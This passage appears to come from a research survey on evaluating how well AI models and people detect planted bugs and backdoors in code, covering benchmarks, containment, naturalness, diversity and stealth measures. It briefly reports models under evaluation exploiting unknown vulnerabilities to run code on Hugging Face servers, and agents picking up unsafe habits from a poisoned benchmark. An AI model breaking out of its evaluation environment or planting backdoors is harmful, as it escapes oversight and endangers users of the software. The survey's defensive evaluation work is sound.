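The rates varied widely between models. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, which publishes the full results, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with a 49% detection rate and a 17% false-alarm rate, and a version of GPT-5.2 Codex with 46% and 0%. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so the three-point gap in detection means little, and the absence of false alarms may mean little too. Zero false alarms on ten clean programs, for example, would still be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 28%. The models date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better.

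In one program, Claude Opus 4.6 found that the altered function ran a system command, but classified this as a legitimate feature without checking where the command came from. A scorer that gave credit for mentioning the right function would count this as a success, even though the agent missed the backdoor. Scoring should therefore require agents to explain what is wrong as well as where.

Grabowski and colleagues believe that a skilled person could spot their backdoors relatively easily, but they did not measure this. No published evaluation appears to have measured how well people detect backdoors that a language model wrote across several files. The closest work is CyberForge's model-written weaknesses, nearly all in single files, and the small sets of human-written backdoors. An evaluator could combine these approaches by having a model plant backdoors that need changes in two or more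 files, validating each with a trigger, and giving the same cases and safe controls to human reviewers and AI detectors under the same time limit.

### Keeping planted code contained

A planted vulnerability is a working flaw in software that people may use, so evaluators should put it only in an isolated copy of the project. The copy should have no connection to the original repository or the services that distribute packages, and its name and version should make it hard to mistake for the real release. Evaluators should not submit a planted fault to a live project to see whether its maintainers notice. Grabowski and colleagues state that their backdoors are artificial and that the original projects are legitimate, which protects those projects from false rumours.

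CyberForge builds and runs its cases in containers, which separate a program from the rest of the computer. Agents that later worked on repairing the cases had no network access and could not see the correct patch. Blocking network access also protects the measurement, because a detector with internet access could download the original project and compare the two versions line by line. Containing the detector has become a practical concern as well. Lbath and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that models under evaluation had found previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them to find a way to run code on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

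The proofs can also be harmless. CyberForge's proofs show that a weakness exists and that input can reach it, but they carry no malicious payload. For a planted backdoor, the secret input could give access to a dummy account or write a marker to a file, which is enough for the oracle.

Publishing the finished cases, as CyberForge, ROSARUM and BinaryAudit do, lets other researchers check the results and test new detectors. But public cases can end up in the training data of later models, which may then recognise the answers. They might also teach insecure habits. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes experiments with agents that rewrite their own tools to do better on a benchmark. After working on a poisoned benchmark, the agents used an unsafe way of reading a common type of data file, even on new tasks where the safe way was sufficient. A version of the benchmark meant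 to make agents add backdoors largely failed.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the validation method, the mix of weaknesses and the results, but share the altered code only with researchers who agree to keep it isolated. Before the test, the evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of each patch, a short fingerprint that changes if the patch does. Anyone who later receives the patches can confirm that they are the ones used in the test.

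## How natural model-written faults are

Evaluators usually ask whether seeded faults are natural, meaning that they resemble real ones. They do this because they cannot check whether reviewers find seeded and real faults equally often when nobody has found the real ones yet. Researchers use "natural" in at least four senses, and a fault can be natural in one sense but not another.

### Four meanings of naturalness

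A fault's size and location are the easiest to measure. An evaluator counts the lines, functions and files that each patch changes in a seeded set and in a set of real fixes, then compares the distributions. A program can do this without understanding the code, but the comparison doesn't measure what each edit does. In the online shop, a patch that made weight() return grams and one that made it return the customer's age could both change one line of one function, and they would count as equally natural.

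Naturalness can also mean that the seeded set has the same kinds of mistakes as real code, in similar proportions. The evaluator sorts both sets into types, such as wrong comparisons and missing branches, and compares the shares. Sonwane and colleagues rely partly on this comparison when they argue for accidental faults. The result depends on how narrow the types are, because a bug that returns grams and one that returns the customer's age count as the same kind if both fall under "wrong value returned".

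A stricter standard is that experts cannot tell seeded faults from real ones. The evaluator shows an expert one of each and asks which is real. Experts who cannot tell will be right about half the time. Chen and colleagues instead asked their engineers which fault they would be more likely to meet at work. A generator could do well on that question by planting only very typical mistakes, although real code also contains odd ones.

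The last sense treats code as text. A language model gives each token a probability *p* based on the text before it, and the token's surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. A line's average surprise per token measures how unusual the line is under the model. In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2016), Ray and colleagues found that buggy lines in Java projects tended to be more surprising than other lines, and that the code became less surprising once developers fixed it. A set of seeded faults with very low surprise would therefore be unlike real faults.

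This measure is circular when a language model wrote the fault. In the earlier example of replacing a "<", the model assigned 18% to "<=", 9% to "!=" and 3% to ">", or 2.5, 3.5 and 5.1 bits of surprise. A generator that picks among them in proportion to those probabilities averages 3.0 bits, compared with 3.7 for a uniformly random choice. If developers who get this line wrong nearly always write ">", real faults would average about 5 bits. The generated faults would then look more ordinary than the real ones, even though most of them would not be the mistake developers usually make. The score mainly reflects how closely the generator follows its own probabilities. Scoring with a different model helps only partly, since models trained on much the same code are likely to assign similar probabilities.

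### Planted and real bugs under fuzzing

None of these measures shows directly whether a detector finds seeded and real faults equally often. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) tested this for fuzzers on a large scale in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*. Most of the seeded bugs came from LAVA, which uses no language model. LAVA finds parts of the input that the program reads but barely uses, and adds code that corrupts memory when those parts hold a particular value.

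The researchers ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, 16 of them from the bug-finding competition Rode0day. Runs lasted one to 28 days and used 733,000 processor-hours in total. According to the published counts for the competition programs, the fuzzers found 828 of the 978 planted bugs. The same programs contained at least 50 publicly reported real bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them.

The experiment's setup partly explains why the fuzzers found none of the real bugs. The researchers had inputs known to trigger 35 of the 50 real bugs. Seventeen of those 35 were in tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic, and needed command-line options that the experiment did not use, so no input could have exposed them. Most of the real bugs also needed a sanitizer to make the memory error visible, and the researchers had not switched one on. They note that improved versions of two of the fuzzers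 later found three of the four known bugs in another program, `file`, though only occasionally.

Their evidence about where bugs lie is stronger. They defined a program's main path as the steps between blocks of code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs lay at most one step from that path. In the program `file`, all the planted bugs were that close, but reaching the two real bugs that needed no sanitizer to detect meant passing through at least two functions off the path. Two bugs are a very small sample, but a plausible cause of the difference is that LAVA plants bugs along the route of a recorded run to guarantee that some input can trigger them.

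The planted bugs also had an artificial weakness. The basic version of AFL, a widely used fuzzer, found 15 of 861 planted bugs, but it found 655 when the researchers gave it a list of constants copied from the program. Many LAVA bugs compare part of the input with a fixed number, so the list contained the numbers needed to trigger them. A later version of LAVA required three input values to satisfy an equation, but several fuzzers got around this by setting two of the values to 0 or 1.

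Bundt and colleagues conclude that planted bugs are much easier to find than real ones but still useful for comparing fuzzers. However, developers had been fuzzing the file utility continuously for years, so the easy real bugs were probably already gone. The comparison is therefore a fair test of what a new detector would face in well-tested software, but not of how bugs look when developers first write them.

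A language model can avoid the fixed numbers and still put its faults in easy places. CyberForge's fuzzer-guided pipeline (Lbath et al.) ranks candidate places partly by how easily an existing fuzzing setup could trigger a fault there. It favours code close to where the program reads its input, with few other checks in the way. This raises the yield but probably reproduces LAVA's bias towards the main path.

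### How far CyberForge's edits match real patches

The gap that Lbath and colleagues measured between the file counts of planted edits and real security patches is a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. They also calculated it for the number of functions changed:

*D* = max |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)| over all values of *x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of planted edits that change at most *x* functions, and *G*(*x*) is the same share for real patches. Suppose 80% of planted edits and 65% of real patches change at most one function, and 95% and 85% change at most two. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so *D* is 0.15 unless the gap is larger at some higher *x*. *D* ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

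Lbath and colleagues compared the number of functions changed in the planted edits and in 300 real patches, and found a distance of 0.165 between the two sets. To judge whether that is large, they split the real patches by source into groups of 200 and 100, and found a distance of 0.190 between those groups. The two groups of real patches therefore differed slightly more from each other than the planted edits differed from real patches. They take this as support for calling the vulnerabilities "near-realistic".

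This comparison somewhat favours the planted set, because smaller samples differ more by chance. If the groups of 200 and 100 came from a single source, they would be about 0.1 apart on average, or slightly less because the counts are whole numbers. The same figure for 1,034 planted edits and 300 real patches is about 0.06, so more of the 0.190 than of the 0.165 could be noise. But 0.165 is still well beyond what chance would produce with samples that large, so the planted edits do differ from the real ones, even if no more than one real collection differs from another.

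The other published distances are less favourable. For the number of hunks, or separate blocks of edits, the distance was 0.243 against a baseline of 0.205. For files, it was nearly twice its baseline. The result for functions is in the main text, and the other two are in an appendix.

All three distances compare counts, so they don't measure whether a developer would make a given mistake, and CyberForge's list of weakness types gives some reason to doubt it. Of its 147 off-by-one errors, such as letting a loop run one step too far, 145 came from the fuzzer-guided pipeline, whose instructions explicitly permit off-by-one changes. The proportion of these errors therefore probably reflects the instructions more than how often developers make them.

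That pipeline also works by weakening existing checks, whereas when a developer's code lacks a check, it is often because nobody wrote one. The resulting code can be the same. But a project that had the check probably makes the same check in similar places, so a reader who notices the pattern may spot the gap.

### Vulnerabilities planted by experts

Human-written seeded faults seem a natural alternative, because an expert who understands a project can design a mistake that suits it. The largest recent set comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analyse the August 2025 final. Several of them were on the winning team, and others worked for Kudu Dynamics, which organised the competition.

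The scored part of the final had 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, modelling them on past vulnerabilities without copying them, so that a language model could not simply recall the answer. A few were real vulnerabilities that turned up while the organisers prepared the tasks. For realism, the organisers chose open-source software important to infrastructure or healthcare and based the tasks on ordinary development. Some tasks involved searching the whole codebase, as developers might before a release, and others involved searching one proposed change.

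To judge how hard the vulnerabilities were to find, Zhang and colleagues ran a plain fuzzer on the relevant parts of each program three times, for up to six hours each time. It found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities, 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The seven finalists' systems found 22 of the 29 that the fuzzer missed, so neither the fuzzer nor the systems found the other seven. Individual systems also missed many of the 34 that the fuzzer found, often because they crashed or ran out of disk space. Zhang and colleagues warn that a low score may reflect an outage rather than a lack of ability.

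Hand-written vulnerabilities were not always natural. Some backdoors contained the word "flag", as in hacking contests, and could be repaired just by deleting the marked code. In Shadowsocks, a program for getting around internet censorship, five of the 63 vulnerabilities repeated one mistake within a single function. Some systems recognised the pattern and repaired instances for which they had no triggering input. According to their notes, the organisers designed the tasks for Shadowsocks and two other projects to test repair and the handling of duplicates. The set's difficulty therefore reflects what the organisers wanted to score as well as how real vulnerabilities are distributed.

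The size of the proposed changes also revealed which ones contained a planted vulnerability. Changes with one had between 163 and 1,407 altered lines, while changes without one had at least 3,200, so a system could have told them apart without reading any code. Nothing suggests that any team used this difference, but it would distort a test of false alarms.

The finalists' systems also found 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities in ten projects. They could therefore find some real vulnerabilities as well as planted ones, but calculating a detection rate would require knowing how many real ones the projects contained.

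Other evidence on human-written seeded faults is mixed, and they may not be realistic. Andrews and colleagues found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. In Bundt and colleagues' experiments, the few bugs planted by hand were about as difficult as those from the improved version of LAVA.

### Human and model bugs in the same programs

Comparisons between collections mix differences in the faults with differences in the code around them. *Tricky²* (Granger, Khati and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this by using the same programming problems throughout. It starts with TrickyBugs, a collection of faulty programs that people had submitted to programming contests, and adds bugs written by two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and a much smaller open model.

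| Set | Starting program | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | Faulty contest entry, left as it was | 3,043 |
| Model only | Corrected entry, with one bug added | 1,361 from each model |
| Mixed | Faulty entry, with a second bug added | 3,043 from each model |

The human bugs are real faults because the contestants made them by accident. All versions of a program share the same tests, so an evaluator can hold the problem constant and compare how detectors handle each kind of bug. One suggested task repeats the expert-judge test with a model as the judge, asking it whether a program's bugs came from a person, a model or both.

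So far, Granger and colleagues have run only a small trial on 135 programs. The model they tested repaired mixed programs less often than programs from either of the other sets, and it repaired none of the mixed programs in C++. They suggest that human and model bugs interact in ways that make repair harder, but the lower rate could also occur without any interaction, because a mixed program has two bugs and a repair counts only if it fixes both. If a model repaired each bug 40% of the time, independently, it would repair both 16% of the time and fail on all 15 mixed C++ programs in about 7% of trials.

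The sets have three other weaknesses as evidence about naturalness. Granger and colleagues checked the altered programs only for syntax and compilation errors, so some added "bugs" may be harmless. They also told the models to choose from a fixed list of error categories, which influences the mix of bugs. TrickyBugs collects corner cases in programs that look correct, so its human-written bugs are probably subtler than most. If a model's bugs turned out to be easier to find than those, this selection could be the reason.

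### Real faults are a selected sample

Every comparison with real faults has a similar problem, because any collection of them contains only faults that somebody noticed and chose to fix. *PROBE* took 20 repositories as they stood on 1 January 2025 and identified 2,457 bugs already present that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. It then had AI agents search the same code.

Across the 20 repositories, the best run found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers fixed, and at most 8.1% of the reports in any run matched one of those bugs. Most of the unmatched reports seem to have been correct. A panel of models judged 84% of a sample of them to be real bugs, and a human grader agreed with the panel on 93% of the cases where both reached a verdict.

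Agents and maintainers therefore find different parts of a larger set of bugs. Missing branches for a type of input that the program should support made up 18.0% of the maintainers' fixes but only 7.7% of the agents' reports. Bugs that appear only in a particular environment made up 10.8% of the fixes and 4.7% of the reports. The difference also holds within each type of bug, where repeated runs of one model typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes.

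Maintainers fix some types of fault more often than others, so the mix of faults among fixes can differ considerably from the mix in the code. Suppose a project has equal numbers of visible failures and subtle calculation errors, and maintainers fix 40% of the visible failures within 18 months but only 10% of the subtle errors. Visible failures would then make up 80% of the fixes. A generator that planted the two types equally would match the mix in the code but look unnatural when compared with the fixes.

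Nobody can correct for this precisely, because the size of the pool is unknown. The researchers fitted three curves to the rate at which maintainers fixed bugs. The three estimates for the next five years were close, at 5,200 to 5,900 bugs fixed, but the estimates of how many bugs maintainers would eventually fix ranged from about 13,000 to about 750,000. The labels are also imperfect. The researchers checked 100 of the 2,457 bugs by hand and rejected 12.

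An evaluator should therefore say which real faults the seeded ones are meant to resemble. Maintainers' fixes are a good reference for predicting which bugs a project will spend time on, but a worse one for security review, because an attacker can use a weakness that no user has reported.

### Evidence for cross-file faults

There is no direct evidence that model-written cross-file faults are natural in any of the four senses. The best evidence on size and place is Lbath and colleagues' result for functions, but nearly all of their planted edits changed only one file. Sonwane and colleagues' FeatAdd patches change more files than real fixes do, but mostly because each patch contains a whole feature.

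Evidence on the kinds of cross-file mistake that models plant is indirect. Sonwane and colleagues report a mix of bug types close to that of human edits, but they do not separate faults that depend on several files. In *PROBE*, missing entries in lookup tables made up 5.1% of maintainers' fixes and 0.7% of agents' reports, and wrong type declarations in a library's public interface made up 4.5% of fixes and 1.1% of reports. A reader often needs to see other files to recognise such mistakes. If models tend to plant the kinds of bug they detect, which is only a guess, they will plant too few of these.

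The expert judgements also don't cover cross-file faults. The engineers in Chen and colleagues' study assessed faults from a generator that reads and edits one file at a time. Measuring surprise is even less informative for cross-file faults. If the scoring model is given only parcel.py, a function gets a similar score whether it returns grams or kilograms, even though only one is correct. The model would need both files to detect the contradiction, and even then the circularity would remain.

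An evaluator could test this fairly cheaply with the 128 multi-file fixes that Nashid and colleagues identified in Defects4J. For each fix, a model would plant a fault involving a similar number of files in the same project. Experts who do not know the project's history would see both faults with all the relevant files and say which was real. If they were only guessing, their score would fall within about nine percentage points of 50% in 95% of such studies. A score of 70% would show that the planted faults are recognisable, and the experts' reasons would help explain why. A score of 55% would be consistent with guessing but would not rule out a modest difference.

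## How varied model-written faults are

A set of seeded faults is diverse if it contains many kinds of fault in fairly equal numbers, spread over different projects and parts of the code. Diversity is separate from naturalness. If 50 faults in the online shop each reversed a comparison, they could all be mistakes that developers make, but they would mostly test whether a reviewer checks comparisons. A set in which weight() returned the customer's age and postage.py charged double on Tuesdays would be more varied but much less realistic.

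The number of types can mislead when a few types dominate. A better measure is the effective number of types, the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

*e*^*H*, where *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of faults of type *i*. Ten equally common types give an effective number of 10. If one type makes up 91% of the set and nine others make up 1% each, *H* is about 0.50 and the effective number is about 1.65, so the set is only a little more varied than one with a single type. The effective number depends on how finely evaluators divide the types, so they can use it only to compare sets sorted by the same scheme.

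### Why repeated faults provide less information

Suppose an evaluator has 200 faults in 20 groups of 10, and the faults in each group are variations on one idea. A reviewer who finds one fault in a group is more likely to find the others. If the overall detection rate is 80% and the correlation within groups is 0.3, a reviewer who has found one fault has an 86% chance of finding another from the same group, compared with 56% for a reviewer who has missed one.

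The design effect measures how much information this correlation costs. For groups of *m* faults with a correlation of *ρ*, it is

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

The 200 faults therefore give about as much information as 200 / 3.7 = 54 independent ones. At a detection rate of 80%, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 74% to 85% for 200 independent faults, but from about 67% to 89% for 54.

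Adding more variations to the 20 groups barely helps, because the effective sample can never exceed 20 / 0.3, or about 67. Using 40 groups of 5, still 200 faults in total, would raise the effective sample to 91.

*RXSynth* (Eslamloo and Roy, 2026) describes a set of 4,275 pairs of faulty and corrected Java methods, which a model generated from only 146 real bugs. Each bug has about 29 pairs on average, and one has 82. If these groups were separate and equal in size, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the set would be worth about 450 independent faults.

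The correlation is unknown and depends on the detector, but an experiment by Eslamloo and Roy suggests that related faults have a lot in common. They trained classifiers to tell faulty methods from corrected ones and scored them by the chance of ranking a random faulty method above a random corrected one, where guessing gives 0.5. The scores were about 0.55 to 0.64 when they kept descendants of the test bugs out of the training data, but one classifier reached 0.83 when they allowed them. They record the source bugs of every pair, so an evaluator can keep relatives out of the training data and estimate the correlation within groups.

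### Bug types in the BugPilot comparison

Sonwane and colleagues compared the types of bug in their five collections. A model summarised the bugs from all five, then repeatedly grouped the summaries until it had ten categories, such as logic errors, missing imports and mistakes in checking input. A model also assigned each bug to one of these categories, using the bug's description and patch.

SWE-smith's bugs skewed towards logic and conditional errors. Most BugInstruct bugs involved inconsistent stored state or copying mistakes, such as two parts of a program unintentionally sharing the same list. Of the synthetic sets, FeatAdd had the most even mix of bug types and came closest to the two human-made sets, SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym.

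Sonwane and colleagues attribute BugInstruct's lack of variety to planting bugs on purpose, but their prompt could explain it more simply. It listed five kinds of bug the agent might plant, all involving shared or unexpectedly changed state, and the agent largely followed the list. A different list might have produced a different mix, so the comparison is weak evidence that deliberate faults are less varied than accidental ones.

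The labels are also doubtful. Among the nine printed FeatAdd examples, the Pygments test that congratulates the developer on better contrast is listed under copying errors, and a mistake in how a library combines web addresses is listed under resource handling. Nine examples are too few to give a reliable error rate, but these two odd labels are a good reason for a person to check a random sample.

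A set of faults spread evenly across bug types would differ from real faults. When Chen and colleagues selected real fixes to train their generator, they tried to balance the bug types, but logic and interface errors remained the most common because they dominated the available fixes.

The ranking changes if diversity means how widely the bugs are spread over projects. The table uses Sonwane and colleagues' counts. The last column assumes, purely for illustration, that each repository has the same number of bugs and that the correlation within a repository is 0.05.

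| Collection | Bugs | Repositories | Bugs per repository | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 | 42 | 165 |
| R2E-Gym | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 168 |
| SWE-smith | 1,000 | 125 | 8 | 741 |
| BugInstruct | 1,000 | 111 | 9 | 714 |
| FeatAdd | 785 | 86 | 9 | 558 |

The human-made collections are concentrated in the fewest projects, because setting up a project and finding suitable fixes in its history takes work. SWE-smith has the narrower mix of fault types but covers over ten times as many projects. An evaluator testing how a reviewer handles unfamiliar code might prefer it for that reason.

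### Different edits can be the same kind of fault

*BugGen* (Jasper, Luu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that plants bugs in hardware designs, which engineers write as code, and tries to avoid repetition. A model divides each module into regions, picks a region and one of eight classes of change, and makes the edit. The system records each edit, steers the model towards regions with fewer edits, and rejects repeats. It produced 500 bug scenarios, each combining two edits, in five parts of OpenTitan, an open-source chip design.

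None of the 500 edits repeats an earlier one, but two edits can differ in wording and still be the same mistake. Jasper and colleagues also measured how evenly the edits were spread over regions that engineers had marked as important. They calculated the number of edits per line in each region, converted these densities into shares, and divided the entropy of the shares by its maximum. A score of 1 means perfectly even coverage, and the average was 0.73. With ten regions, a score of 0.73 would be equivalent to covering about five of them evenly.

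On two small modules, BugGen's coverage score averaged 0.81, compared with 0.71 for Certitude, a commercial tool that makes rule-based changes. This is reasonable coverage, although the score doesn't measure the variety of bug types. Jasper and colleagues did not test BugGen without its record of past edits, so it's unclear how much the record helped. BugGen steers the model away from regions where planted bugs often go undetected, which saves time but leaves out places where the tests are weak and a careful reader might be most useful.

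Running a generator repeatedly is another way to get more faults. Despite the title of their paper, *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection*, Er, İlhan and Kuran (2025) measured only how much a model's repairs vary, so their results do not apply to planted faults. *LLMorpheus* (2024) is more relevant. It describes a tool that uses a model to replace fragments of JavaScript code. The researchers ran the tool five times on one project at each of several temperature settings, which control how randomly the model chooses its words.

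| Temperature | Distinct mutants over five runs | Share found in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,217 | 97% |
| 0.25 | 2,354 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 3,196 | 6% |
| 1.0 | 4,200 | 0.4% |

These results are for CodeLlama 34B, an older model. Some of the other models produced considerably different mutants from run to run, even at temperature 0. With Llama 3.3 70B, for example, only 28% to 59% of the mutants appeared in all five runs, depending on the project. Yet the tests caught a relatively stable share of the mutants across runs, as one would expect if the model kept making similar kinds of change.

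Chen and colleagues measured the variety of bug types directly by calculating the entropy, *H*, of the types that their trained generator produced for each file. They used base-2 logarithms, so the effective number of types is 2^*H*. Averaged over 50 files, the entropy rose from 0.53 bits at temperature 0 to 1.17 at 0.6, then fell to 0.71 at 1.0. They conclude that very high temperatures reduce diversity.

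Part of that fall may come from how entropy was measured. Chen and colleagues drew ten candidates per file, and at temperature 1.0 only 23% were usable, or about two per file. Two faults can have at most 1 bit of entropy, however varied the generator is. Some of the rise from 0.58 bits with five samples per file to 2.06 bits with 200 likewise comes from having more faults to count. A fair comparison would use the same number of usable faults at each setting.

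A more practical measure is how many known real faults a set covers. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) applies this to 851 real Java bugs. With GPT-4o as the generator, 52% of mutants from LLMorpheus and 51% from a newer prompt, LLMut, failed a test that exposes the matching real bug. But LLMorpheus had at least one such mutant for 69% of the real bugs, while LLMut had one for 90%. LLMut produced 1.6 times as many mutants, which probably explains some of the difference. Its mutants also resembled the real bugs more closely in which tests they failed, with an average similarity score of 56%, against 24% for LLMorpheus.

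### Ways to make a set more varied

An evaluator can choose fault types from a taxonomy and assign one to the generator for each fault. *WitnessGym* takes its types from examples for CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known bug patterns. The researchers grouped the patterns by what they violate: the agreed use of a function, a rule about the values passing through the program, or the program's intended logic. They then picked ten types at random, including some from each group. Assigning the types guarantees that all ten appear, but faults of the same type may still be alike.

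In Eslamloo and Roy's first attempt, each prompt to GPT-4o specified an error type, a cause, a trigger and a programming context, partly to encourage variety. The generated methods still clustered in a narrow range of complexity and were shorter and simpler than real ones. Yang and colleagues' model also repeatedly produced simple assignment mistakes.

Past faults can provide more specific guidance. For their main set, Eslamloo and Roy put one or two real bugs and their fixes in each prompt, along with a target size. In a test on one error type with the same generator, methods generated with examples matched the structure of real code better than those generated without them. This is mainly evidence that the code looks natural. Reusing the same examples also creates the groups of related faults described earlier. The generator tended to shorten examples of more than about 20 statements, so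 large methods remained underrepresented.

The evidence on diversity is better for generators trained on past faults. With 200 samples per file, the fault types from Chen and colleagues' trained model had an entropy of 2.06 bits, equivalent to about 4.2 equally common types. A larger model prompted to modify the code reached 1.22 bits, or about 2.3 types. About the same share of each model's faults was usable, so sample size does not explain the gap. However, in Chen and colleagues' main comparison, the prompted model could edit only the functions or classes that a real fix had changed, while the trained model could edit anywhere in the file. If the same restriction applied in the diversity comparison, it would explain part of the gap.

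Using several generators might plausibly make the faults more varied, but this is mostly untested. Eslamloo and Roy gave six models the same prompts and measured how much the structure of the methods they wrote differed from that of real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest average difference, at 0.13, and GPT-5 had the highest, at 0.32. But GPT-5 came closest of the six on the smallest methods. A mixture might cover the range of sizes better than either model alone, although the scores come from only 19 pairs per model in each size group. Eslamloo and Roy did not test a mixture, because they used Claude Opus 4.7 for the whole set.

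Quotas are the most direct way to control the mix of bugs. *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (2026) describes a tool that plants bugs in programs written in Prolog, a logic programming language, and weights each type by how often students make that mistake. In 16,000 generated programs, most types came within two percentage points of their share of students' bugs. But mistakes involving the "cut", a command that stops Prolog from looking for further answers, made up 6.9% of students' bugs and only 1.3% of the generated ones. One possible reason is that a tool can't remove a cut from a program that doesn't contain one.

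Invalid faults can also leave a quota unfilled. In Eslamloo and Roy's first attempt, about 86% of the sampled pairs were valid, but for one of the seven error types only 36% were. In many of the invalid pairs, the supposedly faulty method worked and the "fix" introduced the error. An evaluator who requested equal numbers of each type would get far too few valid faults of that type. Quotas should therefore apply to the faults that pass validation, and the generator should keep running until each type has enough.

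### Variety in how files interact

None of these measures shows whether a set contains varied cross-file faults. The methods in *RXSynth* are isolated, Chen and colleagues' generator edits one file at a time, and each BugGen scenario stays within one module. CyberForge's planted weaknesses fall into 63 categories, but 99% of the weaknesses came from an edit to a single file.

Weakness categories mostly describe what is wrong, such as a missing check on an input's length. They don't specify how the mistake depends on other files. A missing check could be visible in one function, or it could matter only because a function in another file relies on it. Conversely, the same label can cover very different interactions. In the online shop, all of these could count as logic errors:

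- parcel.py returns grams, and postage.py expects kilograms.
- labels.py rounds the weight stored in a shared parcel record before postage.py uses it.
- postage.py reads the list of delivery zones before another file has loaded it.
- A new delivery zone appears in the settings file but not in the price table.

A reviewer could find the first by comparing what a function returns with how its caller uses the result, but miss the other three. Some classifications don't make this distinction. *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection* (2026) sorts 349 Python bugs into nine types and puts those involving several components in a leftover category called "Other/Complex". The detectors, which saw one function at a time, did best on missing checks for empty values, at around 60%, and particularly badly on "Other/Complex".

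An evaluator could give each cross-file fault a second label for the kind of interaction: a returned value, shared data, the order of events, or entries that must match. Suppose 50 faults split 40, 5, 3 and 2 among these kinds. The effective number of kinds is then about 2.0, even if the faults span 20 weakness categories.

To fill the gaps, the generator needs to choose the connection before the mistake. The agent in *SWE-Hub* already does this. It also picks a motive for each edit, such as improving speed or simplifying the code, which should vary the form of the change. An evaluator could add a quota for each kind of interaction and count only faults that pass the checks for cross-file dependence.

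## How hard model-written faults are to find

Even natural and varied faults are useless for comparing reviewers if every reviewer finds all of them or none. An evaluator therefore also needs to know their stealth, which is how often a specified detector misses them at a specified false-alarm rate. Stealth depends on both the fault and the detector, so a fault that one model misses may be obvious to a newer model or to the person who maintains the file.

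The false-alarm rate matters because any detector can miss fewer faults by flagging more code. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to judge 228 short pieces of hardware code, half of them faulty. When the model had to give its verdict before its reasons, it missed 2 of the 114 faulty pieces but rejected 67 of the 114 correct ones. When it was told to reason first, it missed 10 faulty pieces and rejected 22 correct ones, and its share of correct verdicts rose from 70% to 86%.

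Stealth also depends on the detector's budget, such as its reading time or number of runs. A model with a 30% chance of finding a fault on each run would find it 83% of the time in five independent runs, but in practice the runs are far from independent. Mahmud drew five verdicts on each piece of code from each of Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.4, and a model's five verdicts all agreed in 93% to 94% of cases.

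Other uses of the budget can help more. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had models review real pull requests. Letting GPT-5-mini criticise and revise its own review raised its detection rate by 7 to 13 percentage points, depending on which model judged the comments. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 missed 57% of them, while one by Opus 4.6 plus one by GPT-5.4 missed 43%. Both pairs reviewed the same errors, so a single figure for how hard those errors are to find would mean little without the reviewers' names.

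### Tests, readers and repairs

A fault can be hard to catch with tests, hard to notice when reading the code, or hard to repair, and one kind of difficulty doesn't imply the others. Any test of the price catches the postage fault, and restoring one line repairs it, but nobody can recognise it from parcel.py alone. Tests that try only real vouchers miss the TEST100 voucher, but a reader who reaches that line would probably question it.

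Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* that making a bug harder to repair can also make it easier to detect. A bug spread over several statements is harder to repair, but each extra change gives a trained detector more evidence to use.

Surviving the tests is also weak evidence that a change is a fault. Ibrahimzada and colleagues took 300 altered Java methods that compiled and passed every test, and asked 97 people to compare them with the originals. Three people judged each method, and the majority confirmed only 143 of the 300 (48%) as bugs. The researchers balanced the sample across several generators, so this percentage is not an estimate for all such changes. Still, an evaluator who labeled every surviving change a subtle fault would get many labels wrong.

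### Deciding which reports count

A scorer has to match each report to a planted fault. Song's program compares the location and keywords, matches each report to at most one error, and credits each error once per review. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but keyword matching can miss a correct report. If the postage fault is recorded as weight() returning grams, a reviewer who writes that parcels cost a thousand times too much has found the fault without using any of the same words.

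*From Static to Dynamic* (2026) introduces *MCR-Bench*, a set of 2,269 real review tasks that records each defect's description, location, category and severity. For a cross-file fault, the record should also list every location that a correct report might give.

Pereira and colleagues use language models as judges instead. Their three judges, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the same comments and mostly agreed on which review systems did better, but gave different detection rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the lowest rate for eight of the nine systems. On 60 comments that three developers also labelled, it agreed with the majority of developers 72% of the time, though the developers often disagreed with one another. An evaluator should therefore use the same judge for every detector and treat the absolute rates as rough.

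Scorers should also check the reviewer's reasons. Mahmud examined all 1,309 cases in which a model correctly flagged code as faulty, and in 94% the model named the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, flagged 74% of the faulty code but correctly explained only 41% of it. Across the twelve models Mahmud tested, requiring a correct explanation raises the miss rate from 4.3% to 9.8%. Models did most of this checking, but a person reviewed every explanation that the models had labelled as a false claim.

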